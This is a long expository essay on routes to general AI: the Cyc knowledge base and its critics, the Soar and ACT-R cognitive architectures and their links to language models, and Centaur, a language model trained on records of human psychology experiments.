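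The logic is sound, but the rules have exceptions. If each of the six held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold together in about 74%. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step relied on a separate rule that held in 99% of cases, again independently, all hundred would hold together in about 37%. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but the argument would give little support for it. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually true steps can lead to errors, and suggest that a language model might help catch them.

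### Four decades of entries

Lenat gave an early count in *CYC* (1995). Yuxi Liu published a much less friendly account, *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), based on archival research. Their figures show how far the work outgrew the original plan:

| Date | Contents | Labour and cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 (forecast) | Under 1 million frames | About 200 person-years, $50 million | Lenat and Feigenbaum |
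| 1995 | About 100,000 concepts, 1 million hand-written assertions | 100 person-years | Lenat |
| 2023 | Tens of millions of assertions | 2,000 person-years | Lenat and Marcus |
| 2025 | About 30 million assertions | 2,000 person-years, $200 million | Liu |

Two estimates had supported the forecast of a million frames. Multiplying 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each gives 900,000. Minsky had supposed that people store four lasting memories an hour until adulthood, or 800,000 over 200,000 hours. In the 2021 interview, Lenat said that his estimate and those of the colleagues he consulted had all been too low by a factor of ten. The comparison is loose because a frame can hold several assertions, but the project also took ten times the forecast labour.

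Lenat and Feigenbaum had wondered whether a growing knowledge base would slow the encoders down, because related entries would take longer to find, or speed them up, because they could copy and edit old ones. The encoders seem to have become modestly faster. The team wrote about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995 and, based on Liu's total, averaged about 15,000 afterwards. The gain was useful, but the plan depended on the system itself taking over the encoding.

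Cyc was scheduled to switch to learning by reading in the mid-1990s. It did help its encoders by suggesting generalisations and pointing out contradictions, but it never switched to directing its own learning. In 2021 Lenat said that the common-sense part was nearly finished and that his staff were mostly entering specialised knowledge for particular uses, such as care in a certain hospital or clogged oil pipes. Two years later, he and Marcus still described people checking each assertion before it was added. They conceded that Cyc's English was often not good enough, and they proposed large-scale reading as future work.

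Cyc's failure counts against the 1987 argument by its own standard, because Lenat and Feigenbaum insisted that AI experiments must be able to prove their builders wrong. If a defender can always say the threshold is higher, no result could refute the claim. The failure is weaker evidence about knowledge in general, because Cyc's methods for reading and learning were poor, so nobody found out what a strong learner would have done with the same 30 million assertions.

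### Facts about the world, with few about thinking

Cyc's store is almost entirely knowledge about the world. Even its statements about people, for example that they love their children, are facts for Cyc to reason with. Lenat and Marcus list sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, and deliberately leave out faithful imitation of human cognition, including its error rates and delays.

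Some knowledge of how experts think did enter Cyc. When Cyc reached the right answer too slowly, the team showed its steps to human experts and asked how they avoided such cumbersome reasoning. The team often turned the experts' replies into new specialised reasoners. But this knowledge came from experts' descriptions of their own thinking, not from psychological experiments, so Cyc's record is a poor guide to what would happen if builders started from a tested theory of how people remember, decide and learn.

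### The critics and Lenat's last defence

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith replied to Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He objected that they went straight from broad intuitions about knowledge to a construction plan, skipping the hard conceptual work in between, such as explaining what gives a representation its meaning. They treated knowledge as a stock of explicit statements, whereas Smith thought a statement's meaning depends on how someone taking part in the world uses it in a particular situation.

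The sentence "The meeting starts in an hour" is useful only to someone who knows when the speaker said it and what time it is now. Cyc's contexts address some of this by letting an encoder record the time and place at which a statement holds, but they do not give the system any part in the events it describes. Lenat and Feigenbaum had planned to describe perception and movement only in enough detail for Cyc to reason about people who perceive and move. If Smith was right, more assertions of the same kind would not fill the gap.

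Outsiders later judged Cyc mostly by its results. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI" in a book quoted by *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* gives a general reason to expect such failures: methods that exploit growing computer power tend to beat hand-built knowledge. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) was kinder and called the project "a magnificent experiment", though he had never managed to use Cyc himself.

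Liu found that Cyc never appeared on public benchmarks and that researchers outside Cycorp made little use of it. The commercial uses he could identify involved standard methods that larger firms also sold. Cycorp's own reports are therefore almost the only evidence against the critics' view, though the lack of benchmark results does not prove that Cyc reasoned badly.

The 2023 paper with Marcus is Lenat's fullest late defence of Cyc. It argues that language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct. ChatGPT, for example, produced the answer that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Cyc could check a model's claims and give the source of every step in an argument. It could also generate millions of true statements to train a model on, including those too obvious for anyone to write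 down, such as the fact that people believe cats can breathe.

In return, a language model could translate English into CycL. The Cyc team tried this with GPT-3, an early language model, on a question about someone touching a blue object in Paris. The translation looked right at first glance, but it represented the date, rather than the person, as touching the object. Lenat and Marcus hoped that it might still be easier for Cyc to repair such a translation than to produce one from the English alone.

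The paper's most concrete evidence comes from a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical links between patients' genetic mutations and their diseases were very noisy. For each link, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain it, such as one from a mutation through a gene and a protein to early bone loss. A chain often implied something else that the team could check in patient records, such as slightly raised vitamin D. Using statistics to find links and stored knowledge to explain them is sensible, but the paper reports no success rate and no test of a combined system against a language model alone. Language models have since learned a good deal of common sense from text, which weakens the case for writing it by hand but not the case for arguments whose sources a doctor can inspect.

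Lenat died on 31 August 2023, a month after the date on the paper. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus quotes a researcher whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades, and who granted that industry now had knowledge bases with a billion facts but thought that none could express as wide a range of human thoughts as Cyc's could. Cycorp has continued as a private company, and by Liu's account it was financially stable and had been funded entirely by commercial work since 2016. OpenCyc, a free version of part of the system, had shut down. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) adopts the list of sixteen capabilities and the aim of making AI reason from common sense. But it criticizes Cyc as proprietary and complex, and suggests that its approach may never have spread because the system is closed.

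## Soar, ACT-R and the case for starting from the human mind

Cyc's staff wrote down a great deal of what people know but very little about how they think. Builders of cognitive architectures have worked mainly on how people think and left most facts about the world for later.

Soar and ACT-R have been especially influential architectures. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s as a route to general intelligence. ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed at the same university, is mainly a theory of human cognition. Psychologists use it to predict how long people take to do a task and which mistakes they make. In a 2007 talk, Laird asked whether cognitive science was the right method for AI. According to *CogSci 2007* (2007), a blog report by an audience member, he said he wanted human-level AI and considered a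 cognitive architecture fundamental to it.

### The argument from the one working design

The case for building in the best available account of human cognition rests on four claims:

1. The human mind is the one design known to produce general intelligence.
2. The number of possible designs is enormous.
3. A small change to one mechanism can alter the behaviour of the whole system unpredictably.
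4. A search for a working design should therefore begin as close as possible to the human one.

Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson oppose copying the human mind, but they concede in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* that most knowledge of how intelligence works comes from studying people. Still, it is harder to call the mind the only working design now that language models can write programs and discuss almost any subject, because nobody modelled them on human memory or decision-making. A defender of the human model can reasonably answer that these systems are not yet fully general, or that they learned from text that people wrote. Even so, the human mind is no longer the only starting point with impressive results.

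The number of possible designs doubles with each yes-or-no choice. Suppose there are 40 such choices, including whether memories fade and whether the system can do two things at once. They allow about 1.1 trillion designs, and a laboratory that tested a thousand a day would need about three million years to try them all. If psychologists had already settled 30 of the choices correctly, only 1,024 designs would remain, and the laboratory could test them in about a day.

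This is a problem only if the choices interact, because a builder who could test each one separately would need only 40 comparisons. Anyone making this argument therefore has to give a reason to think that the right setting for one part depends on the settings of the others.

### Loosemore on small changes with large effects

The cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore gave the strongest version of that reason in posts to a mailing list about advanced AI, which he gathered in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006). He started from research on systems made of many simple parts that adapt and exchange messages. Most such systems become chaotic or lock up. A few produce orderly patterns that nobody can derive mathematically from the rules for the parts, and Loosemore called only these systems "complex".

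His example was John Conway's game Life, in which every square of a grid is alive or dead. At each step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. The rules include nothing about movement, but they produce "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid, and "glider guns", which repeatedly produce new gliders. Loosemore believed that nobody would ever find equations that derive all such patterns from the rules, so the only way to discover them is to run the game.

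A small change to the rules can transform the outcome. Under Conway's rules, two adjacent live squares on an otherwise empty grid die at the next step. If two live neighbours were also enough to bring a dead square to life, the same pair would start a pattern that expanded for ever. That case is simple enough to work out on paper, but most are not.

Loosemore thought that AI designers are mistaken to choose parts that resemble the behaviour they want from the whole. For example, a designer who wants a machine to weigh evidence sensibly may build it from parts that each apply Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The machine may run well for a while on a few tidy facts from the programmer, but Loosemore expected it to gradually stop working once it had to form its own concepts from experience. He compared this to covering a gently curved surface with flat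 tiles, which seem to fit if one looks at only a few.

Loosemore (2013) argued in *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* that human cognition is almost certainly a *partial* complex system. Elsewhere he imagined a mind in which 99% of the mechanisms make sense and the other 1% serve no purpose anyone can identify. An engineer who removed that 1% might destroy the intelligence and would not know what to replace the missing mechanisms with. Loosemore therefore recommended copying human cognition as closely as possible and then adjusting its parameters to close the remaining gap, because evolution had already done the hard part of the search. His argument was about risk, since he did not claim to know that intelligence is complex in his sense and thought nobody could find out in advance.

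Loosemore's argument is a good reason to distrust a design that exists only on paper, but it doesn't by itself justify starting from the human mind. If tiny differences can ruin a system, an imperfect copy of human cognition may be no better than a design with no human features at all. His case requires that designs close to the human one tolerate small errors fairly well. There is some evidence that they do, since people differ widely in memory, speed and attention, and many people still think well after a brain injury. But evolution has had a long time to make the brain tolerate common kinds of variation, and nobody knows whether the design would also tolerate the mistakes a psychologist might make in copying it.

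Neural networks offer another way around the problem. Training depends on how well the whole network performs, so the builder doesn't have to predict its behaviour from its parts. Loosemore wanted AI researchers to run systematic experiments on how mechanisms affect overall performance, and training automatically runs a vast number of small experiments of that kind. He also said his theory would predict AI's fifty years of disappointment, which was better evidence in 2006 than it is now. His argument supports experiment at least as strongly as it supports starting from the human mind.

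### What the base system contains

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a plan for AGI research, quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wanted to begin with "minimal, although extensive, built-in capabilities". A cognitive architecture fits this seemingly contradictory description quite well, because it contains few facts but a good deal of machinery.

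Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, who had worked on ACT-R, described the machinery that their architectures share in *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017). They borrowed the name from particle physics, but by the time of a symposium that AAAI (2018), the main American AI society, held the next year, researchers were calling it the *Common Model of Cognition*. It is not a program. The podcast Brain Inspired's *BI 158 Paul Rosenbloom* describes it as an attempt at consensus on the minimal components of a human-like mind. The components are easiest to understand through an example, such as a person hearing the phone ring:

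| Component | What it does | When the phone rings |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns signals from the senses into a form the rest of the system can use | Registers a ringing sound on the left |
| Working memory | Holds whatever the system is dealing with now | Holds the sound and the person's current goal |
| Declarative long-term memory | Stores facts and experiences | Supplies the fact that the doctor promised to call |
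| Procedural long-term memory | Stores knowledge of what to do and when | Selects the act of reaching for the phone |
| Action | Sends commands to the body | Moves the arm |

Working memory connects the other components. Procedural memory selects one act based on the contents of working memory. The act may be a movement, a request for a fact from declarative memory, or a change to working memory itself. The contents of working memory then change, and procedural memory selects again.

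Each of these cycles takes about 50 milliseconds in a person. Many processes can run in parallel during a cycle, but the system chooses only one deliberate act, so a five-second decision includes at most about a hundred such acts. Planning results from enough of these cycles in sequence with the right knowledge in memory, not from a dedicated component. Both long-term memories keep changing while the system is in use, so learning isn't a separate, earlier stage.

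The architecture supplies the table's first two columns, but not the knowledge about phones and doctors in the right-hand column. An engineer who builds a robot on this plan doesn't need to keep the 50-millisecond cycle, and can run it faster if the hardware allows. The figure matters to psychologists because it lets them predict how long a sequence of steps will take.

### How Soar learns from an impasse

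Soar chooses among *operators*, which are actions in the world or steps of thought. In each cycle, some of its rules propose operators that suit the situation, and others assign preferences among them. If the preferences single out one operator, Soar applies it. Otherwise it reaches an *impasse*, which it treats as a new problem to solve.

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel to the kitchen and is in a hall with two doors. Its rules propose both doors but don't rank one above the other.

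1. Soar detects the tie and sets itself the subgoal of choosing a door.
2. It uses its knowledge of the building to imagine going through each one. The left door leads to the kitchen, the right door to a cupboard.
3. It concludes that the left door is better, which ends the impasse, and the robot goes through.
4. Soar traces which facts the conclusion depended on and stores a new rule: when the goal is to reach a room, and one door leads there while the other leads to a dead end, prefer the door that leads there.

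Soar's builders call the last step *chunking*. The new rule leaves out the colour of the walls because the reasoning never used it, so the rule can apply in other buildings. The next time the robot faces such a choice, it picks the right door in one cycle without imagining anything. With practice, people similarly come to do automatically what once required careful thought.

Other impasses occur when no rule proposes an operator, or when Soar has chosen one but doesn't know how to carry it out. Soar handles them all the same way, so it learns wherever its knowledge runs out. But chunking only turns slow reasoning into quick reactions, and that reasoning depends on what the system already knows. If the robot has the wrong map, it will store a bad rule and repeat its mistake more quickly the next time.

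Laird's group later added other kinds of learning and memory. *CogSci 2007* mentions reinforcement learning, long-term memories for facts and for past episodes, and a module for mental images, which might help with a jigsaw by letting the system imagine turning a piece to see if it fits. In the demonstration of episodic memory, a simulated tank that needed to find a landmark could search its memories for where it had seen the landmark before.

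### ACT-R's equation for memory

ACT-R gives every stored fact an activation, a number that determines how quickly and reliably the system can retrieve it. Part of the activation depends on the fact's history of use:

B = ln(sum of t^−d)

Here t is the time since one past use of the fact, and the sum includes every past use. The decay rate d is usually 0.5, so t^−d equals 1 divided by the square root of t.

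Suppose the system used a fact 4 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago. The recent use contributes 1/√4 = 0.5, and the older one contributes 1/√100 = 0.1. The sum is 0.6, so B = ln(0.6) ≈ −0.51. If the system then doesn't use the fact for a minute, the uses are 64 and 160 seconds old and contribute 0.125 and about 0.079, so B falls to about −1.59.

The equation encodes the finding that people forget quickly at first and then more and more slowly, roughly as a power of the time since they last used the memory. For a fact used only once, each doubling of the delay lowers the activation, B, by about 0.35, whether the delay grows from one second to two or from one year to two. The equation also accounts for practice, because each extra use adds a term to the sum and raises B.

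Two more equations use activation to predict how long retrieval takes and how likely it is to succeed. If nothing else affects the fact's activation, retrieval time is proportional to e^−B, so the minute's wait in the example makes retrieval take nearly three times as long. The chance of retrieval follows an S-shaped curve around a threshold. With a threshold of −1 and a noise setting of 0.25, the same wait lowers the chance from about 88% to about 9%.

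*Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), by Anderson and Lael Schooler, suggests why memory might work this way. They measured how likely a word was to reappear in newspaper headlines or parents' speech to children, and a sender in Anderson's email, after different gaps. The likelihood fell roughly as a power of the time since the last appearance, much as memory does. If a fact's past use predicts whether someone will need it again, it makes sense to keep recently and frequently used facts easy to retrieve. An engineer could reach the same conclusion without studying people.

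### How well these models match people

ACT-R has been most successful at explaining the detailed timing of human behaviour. In an experiment Anderson published in 1974, people memorised sentences that put a person in a place, such as a hippie in a park. When the person and the place each appeared in only one sentence, people took about 1.11 seconds to recognise the sentence. When each appeared in three, they took about 1.36 seconds. In ACT-R, this happens because each idea in a test sentence has a limited amount of activation to divide among the facts connected with it. When an idea has more connections, each fact gets a smaller share and takes longer to retrieve.

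The architecture can also reproduce human errors. Children often say "broke" at first, then "breaked" for a while, then "broke" again. Niels Taatgen and Anderson modelled this in *Why Do Children Learn to Say "Broke"?* (2002). Their model first retrieves past tenses it has heard. It then forms the regular rule and applies it to irregular verbs whose past tense it can't retrieve in time. As it hears those past tenses more often, their activation rises and the mistakes disappear without anyone correcting it.

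A good match is weaker evidence than it looks if the modeller can adjust the model until it fits. Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler pointed out in *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000) that a flexible theory may fit almost any result people could plausibly have produced. ACT-R's modellers can set the decay rate, the threshold and the noise, and they write the rules for each task. They limit this freedom by keeping many settings the same across tasks, and the results are more convincing when they do.

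The memory equation also makes a wrong prediction about spaced practice. Suppose one student studied a word 100 and 101 seconds ago, and another studied it 100 and 400 seconds ago. The sums are about 0.20 and 0.15, so the equation predicts that the student who crammed will remember the word better. Over longer periods, though, people usually remember more when they space out their practice. Philip Pavlik and Anderson therefore changed the equation in 2005 so that a memory decays faster if it was already highly active when the person practised it. The change works, but a builder who had treated the standard equation as settled knowledge would have built in an error.

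Andrea Stocco and colleagues (2021) tested the Common Model against brain activity. Their paper, *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data Supports the Notion of a "Common Model of Cognition"*, used functional MRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood flow, from 200 people doing seven kinds of task. They matched each of the model's components to a brain region and used the connections between them to predict which regions influence which others. They then compared the model with three rivals in which regions formed a hierarchy and three in which regions all communicated through a central hub. The Common Model accounted for the data far better than any rival, both within each task and across all seven.

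This is a more demanding test than fitting reaction times, because the same arrangement had to work for very different tasks. But it ranks only seven candidates, and an eighth might do better. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom co-wrote the paper, so a test by a group with a rival theory would be valuable. Even if the model describes the human brain correctly, a machine with the same arrangement might not be intelligent.

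### A robot that learns games from instruction

Rosie, a Soar agent from Laird's group at the University of Michigan, offers more direct evidence about capability. A person teaches it a game in English by describing the goal, the legal moves and any positions to avoid. Rosie asks for the meaning of any word it doesn't know, stores the definition, and connects it to the objects in front of the agent. It then searches for moves that reach the goal. Chunking speeds up its reasoning as it works.

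James Kirk and Laird reported in *Learning Hierarchical Symbolic Representations to Support Interactive Task Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2019) that an agent of this kind learned 40 games and puzzles, needing only one explanation of each new concept. They measured the teacher's effort by counting words. Later games were often quicker to teach because the teacher didn't have to repeat concepts the agent had learned in earlier ones.

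Rosie learns a game from very little data, while a self-play system may play millions of games to master one, but the two learn different things. Rosie learns what the game is and can then play it by searching, which is enough for small puzzles. A self-play system usually starts with the rules and learns to play well.

Rosie's builders also gave it knowledge of English grammar, basic physical actions, and methods for taking instruction, none of which have anything to do with Soar's theory of the mind. To find out how much the human-like architecture contributes, someone would have to give the same knowledge to a system with a different architecture and teach it the same games. Without that comparison, Rosie shows that Soar is sufficient for this kind of learning, but not that Soar's resemblance to human cognition is responsible for it.

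### Joining an architecture to a language model

A language model can supply much of the knowledge that Soar's builders used to write by hand. Kirk, Laird and two colleagues tried this in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning Through Agent Analysis* (2024), where a simulated robot had to work out where objects belonged in tasks such as tidying a kitchen. The agent prompted a language model for several possible goals for each object, then checked whether it could interpret the words and detect the things they referred to. It returned faulty answers to the model with an explanation of what was wrong, and then had the model choose among the goals that passed. The robot completed between 77% and 94% of a task without human help, and all of it when a person could approve or reject the suggestions.

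The architecture was useful here because it had information about what was in the room and what the robot could do that the language model lacked. But many of the checks would be just as helpful in a program that didn't resemble a human mind.

More recent systems make closer use of the psychology. *Cognitive LLMs* (Siyu Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM-ACTR, which converts the internal states of an ACT-R model of decision-making into numerical form and uses them to train extra layers in a language model. It did better on manufacturing decisions than language models that only reasoned step by step in words. *Human-Like Remembering and Forgetting in LLM Agents* (2025) applies ACT-R's activation equation to a conversational agent's memory, so that whether the agent recalls something depends on how recently and how often it has been used, as well as on its relevance.

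In these systems, nearly all the general knowledge comes from pretraining on human text, and the architecture organises it. They are much better evidence for adding ideas from psychology to a capable learner than for starting with psychology alone.

Robert Wray, Kirk and Laird argue in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (2025) that designs familiar from older architectures keep reappearing in agents that engineers build around language models. For example, an agent may keep separate stores for facts and past events, or repeat a cycle of observing, deciding and acting. This would support the Common Model if the engineers had arrived at these designs independently, but many of them had read the same psychology, and some designs, such as observing before acting, are so natural that almost any builder would choose them.

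### Intelligence that need not resemble a person's

Wang and colleagues object to the goal of copying people. They want a theory of intelligence in general, with human and computer intelligence as two special cases. They argue that a machine must resemble people in some fundamental respects but not in all, and that some features of human thought may be accidents of history. They complain that cognitive scientists rarely separate the features every intelligent system needs from those only people have. In their view, a builder should copy something people do only if there is a reason why *any* intelligent system should do it.

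Supporters of a human start can accept most of this, since they argue only about where the search should begin. For some features, they can also give the reason that Wang and colleagues ask for. Anderson and Schooler's study provides one for the memory equation, because recent memories are useful to anything that lives in a world where recent events tend to recur.

Wang and colleagues disagree with Loosemore mainly about features that have no known purpose. They would leave such a feature out until someone justified it, while Loosemore would keep it because it might belong to the inexplicable 1% on which everything else depends. With an architecture, a builder can at least run the system with and without the feature and compare the results. The test has to cover a wide range of tasks over a long time, because Loosemore expected a tidied-up system to do well at first.

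The two sides agree about how thinking proceeds more than their argument suggests. Wang and colleagues criticise mainstream AI for using a fixed procedure to solve each problem the same way every time. They would rather have the system link many small steps together as it runs, depending on its experience and circumstances. Soar and ACT-R choose their next step in much the same way in every cycle.

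### Whether a machine should inherit human limits

People forget things, can keep only a few items in mind, and struggle to do two demanding tasks at once. A faithful copy of the human mind would have these weaknesses too, even though a computer can store a fact perfectly for years.

Some apparent weaknesses, such as forgetting, are useful. With a decay rate of zero, ACT-R would never forget, because B would depend only on how many times the system had used a fact. For someone who parks in a different space every day, this morning's memory of parking would then be no more active than one from last year. With the usual decay rate, a memory from 8 hours ago contributes twice as much as one from 32 hours ago, so today's space is more likely to come to mind.

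It is harder to see what a machine gains from a working memory that holds only a few items. Most supporters of cognitive architectures would happily make it bigger, but that is hard to reconcile with Loosemore's argument that small changes can have large and unpredictable effects. If he is right, nobody can know that a larger working memory is safe, because other parts of the mind may depend on its small size. If builders can remove human limits one at a time without trouble, then the parts of a mind interact less strongly than he feared, and there is less need to start from the human design. Supporters can avoid the dilemma only by claiming that some changes are safe and others are not, and then they need experiments to tell which are which.

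### Why cognitive architectures have not scaled

Soar and ACT-R have been available for decades without producing anything like general intelligence. Adams and colleagues adopt Laird and Wray's list of twelve requirements for an architecture, including large bodies of diverse knowledge, knowledge about its own thinking, and learning while it works. They also repeat Laird and Wray's warning that an architecture that meets some of these requirements can't necessarily be extended to meet the rest. Soar's episodic memory may have been an early example. *CogSci 2007*, written by an audience member, says Laird admitted in answer to a question that Soar's way of storing episodes would not scale well, though the writer was not certain of this.

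Soar can handle larger sets of rules and more complex tasks than critics sometimes suppose. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (1993) describes a Soar system that had learned more than 100,000 rules, and the methods Robert Doorenbos developed to keep it from slowing down as the number grew. In 1997 a Soar program called TacAir-Soar flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft in a 48-hour military simulation, where it followed complex missions, communicated with other pilots and accepted new orders in flight.

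But people had to write TacAir-Soar's knowledge of flying and tactics, much as Cyc's staff wrote its assertions. Adapting the system to hospital care would have meant writing another large set of rules. More computing power lets a neural network learn from more data, but it makes a system like TacAir-Soar faster without adding much to its knowledge. Sutton's argument from the record of AI research therefore applies to cognitive architectures as well as to Cyc. Supporters can fairly reply that nobody has spent as much on a cognitive architecture as companies spend on language models, but they would also have to explain how the money would be used. The most promising answer so far is to have a language model supply the missing knowledge, which means giving up the idea that the architecture is the main thing to build first.

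### Which psychology to build in

A builder who wants to start from the human mind also has to decide which account of it to believe. Soar and ACT-R can't both be right about people, though either might work in a machine. Soar stores memories of past episodes separately, whereas ACT-R keeps them in the same declarative memory as facts. Soar learns new rules by resolving impasses, while ACT-R learns them by merging rules it has used one after the other.

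The Common Model avoids such conflicts by including only what its proponents think the field agrees on. But Thomas Hinrichs and Kenneth Forbus warn in *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) that there may be little agreement on what to include, or even on how detailed the description should be. They also worry that a premature standard could push promising alternatives aside. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, question whether the evidence for convergence is good enough.

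*2017 Symposium* (2017), written by the organisers of a meeting about the model, accepts that the model is incomplete. It says that a missing feature often marks a place where researchers still need to reach a consensus, and doesn't imply that the feature is unimportant. Leaving out disputed parts is a sound way to run a research programme, but anyone building a machine has to fill each gap with a guess before the machine will run.

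Loosemore's *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* argues that if psychologists look for the best model of each part of cognition separately, the models will never fit together into one theory. An architecture that combines the best equation for memory with the best account of attention could fail for this reason. Loosemore proposed that researchers instead generate large families of models within a framework for the whole mind and keep those that satisfy many constraints at once. Newell had wanted something similar when he argued for unified theories of cognition, and Soar was his attempt at one.

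An imperfect theory can still be useful as a prior. Like any prior, it does the least harm when the builder leaves room for it to be wrong, for instance by letting the system adjust its own decay rate or by testing several kinds of memory. A builder who trusts none of the theories can instead train a model directly on records of what people did in psychological experiments, as was done with a system called Centaur.

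## Centaur: fitting a model to records of human behaviour

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made Centaur by further training a language model on the results of 160 psychology experiments. They wanted one model that could predict human behaviour in any experiment someone could describe in words, as a step towards the unified theory of cognition that Newell had called for.

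### Turning experiments into text

The team wrote out the experiments by hand and called the collection Psych-101. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session. It opens with the instructions and then records, for each trial, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened as a result. A pair of marks encloses every key press so the training program can find it.

Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, or about 178 each. Many come from gambling tasks, and others from experiments on memory, planning and learning to sort things into categories. The collection leaves out experiments that text cannot convey, and its participants come disproportionately from rich Western countries.

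Centaur's starting point was Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion weights and a great deal of knowledge from pretraining. The team froze all of those weights and added small *adapters* beside them. If X is the input to a layer and W is its table of weights, the layer normally computes XW. With an adapter, it computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are two thin tables and α sets how much they count. A layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs has 64 million weights. The team's adapters were eight numbers wide, so for that layer L₁ and L₂ would hold only 128,000 between them. Over the whole network, the adapters added 0.15% to the number of weights, or roughly 105 million. Training them took about five days on one graphics processor.

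### From a transcript to a predicted choice

Suppose a participant can press F or J to play one of two slot machines, and wants as many points as possible. So far they have pressed F and won 38 points, then J for 61, then J again for 57. The transcript runs up to the mark just before the fourth key press.

1. Centaur processes the text so far and gives a probability to each possible continuation. Say it gives J 80% and F 20%.
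2. The program looks up what the participant did and computes a penalty, −ln(p), where p is the probability Centaur gave to that key. The penalty is 0.22 if the participant pressed J and 1.61 if they pressed F.
3. During training, the program adjusts the adapters to make such penalties smaller. During a test, it only records the penalty.
4. The participant's real choice and its result go into the transcript, and Centaur predicts the fifth choice.

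Lower scores are better, and someone who always guessed 50% for each key would score 0.69. Only key presses count towards the score, so predicting the wording of the instructions doesn't improve it. Winning points doesn't improve it either, so when a participant makes a foolish choice, Centaur scores best by predicting that choice.

### How well Centaur predicts people

The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tried it on experiments that were missing from Psych-101. The table gives the average penalty per response:

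| Test | Centaur | Llama without the adapters | Established cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | No suitable model |

For new participants, the drop from 0.56 to 0.44 means the typical probability given to the person's actual choice rose from about 57% to 64%. Centaur beat the specialised cognitive model in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them.

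The second test used a task from Psych-101 but changed its story from spaceships to magic carpets. The third added a third option to a familiar two-option gambling task. The cognitive model scored 0.98, hardly better than the 1.10 for random guessing among three options, but the team had fitted its settings to the two-option version. Psych-101 also included gambling tasks with more than three options, so this was only a moderate change for Centaur. The fourth test used questions based on the American law school entrance exam. Psych-101 had problems about probability and causes, but none about logic.

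The cognitive models were at a disadvantage with new participants. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, but here one group of settings had to serve everyone. Centaur could adjust to a person by using their earlier choices in the transcript. When the team also tested it without those choices in two experiments, it did only about as well as the cognitive models. In those cases, at least, its advantage came from picking up each participant's habits during the session.

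*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) later introduced Psych-201, a collection of nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did on experiments it had not trained on, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This modest gain is evidence that Centaur had learned something that applies beyond the original 160 experiments.

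Other models trained the same way have generalised less reliably. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101. A model with 0.6 billion weights matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants when its adapters were large enough. But on eighteen new experiments, only three of the fourteen beat an ordinary 14-billion-weight model with no training on human choices. Knowledge from pretraining seems to matter more as the experiments become less familiar.

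### Whether Centaur uses the instructions

A model could predict choices well without using any information about the task, because people often repeat themselves or alternate between two keys, and these patterns may be enough. Liu and Ding tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), using the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In one, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens, based on how leafy and branchy each tree is.

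Liu and Ding first removed the instructions, and Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the choices, it still beat the cognitive models on two. They then replaced the original instructions with an instruction to output J every time. Centaur's predictions should have become very poor if it followed this instruction, but it again beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

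The false instruction is a poor test of that claim because the rest of the transcript still showed the participant ignoring it and pressing other keys. An accurate prediction of the participant's next choice should therefore ignore the instruction too. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

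In a finer-grained test of their own models, Oh and Gobet kept the choices and the layout of the transcript but replaced the details of what participants saw and what happened after each choice. This removed 75.7% of the models' gain from training and made their predictions worse than chance. The models therefore depended heavily on the content of the task, at least in the 27 experiments tested. The test doesn't rule out shortcuts in particular experiments, and Liu and Ding's results suggest that some exist.

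### Predicting a choice and making one

Centaur always predicts a person's next choice from a record of their earlier choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the model has to produce the whole sequence of choices itself. The paper illustrates the difference with a task in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. A model that predicts "same as last time" will be right about most of a sensible player's choices, because the player rarely switches. When that model plays on its own, it may never switch machines after the odds change.

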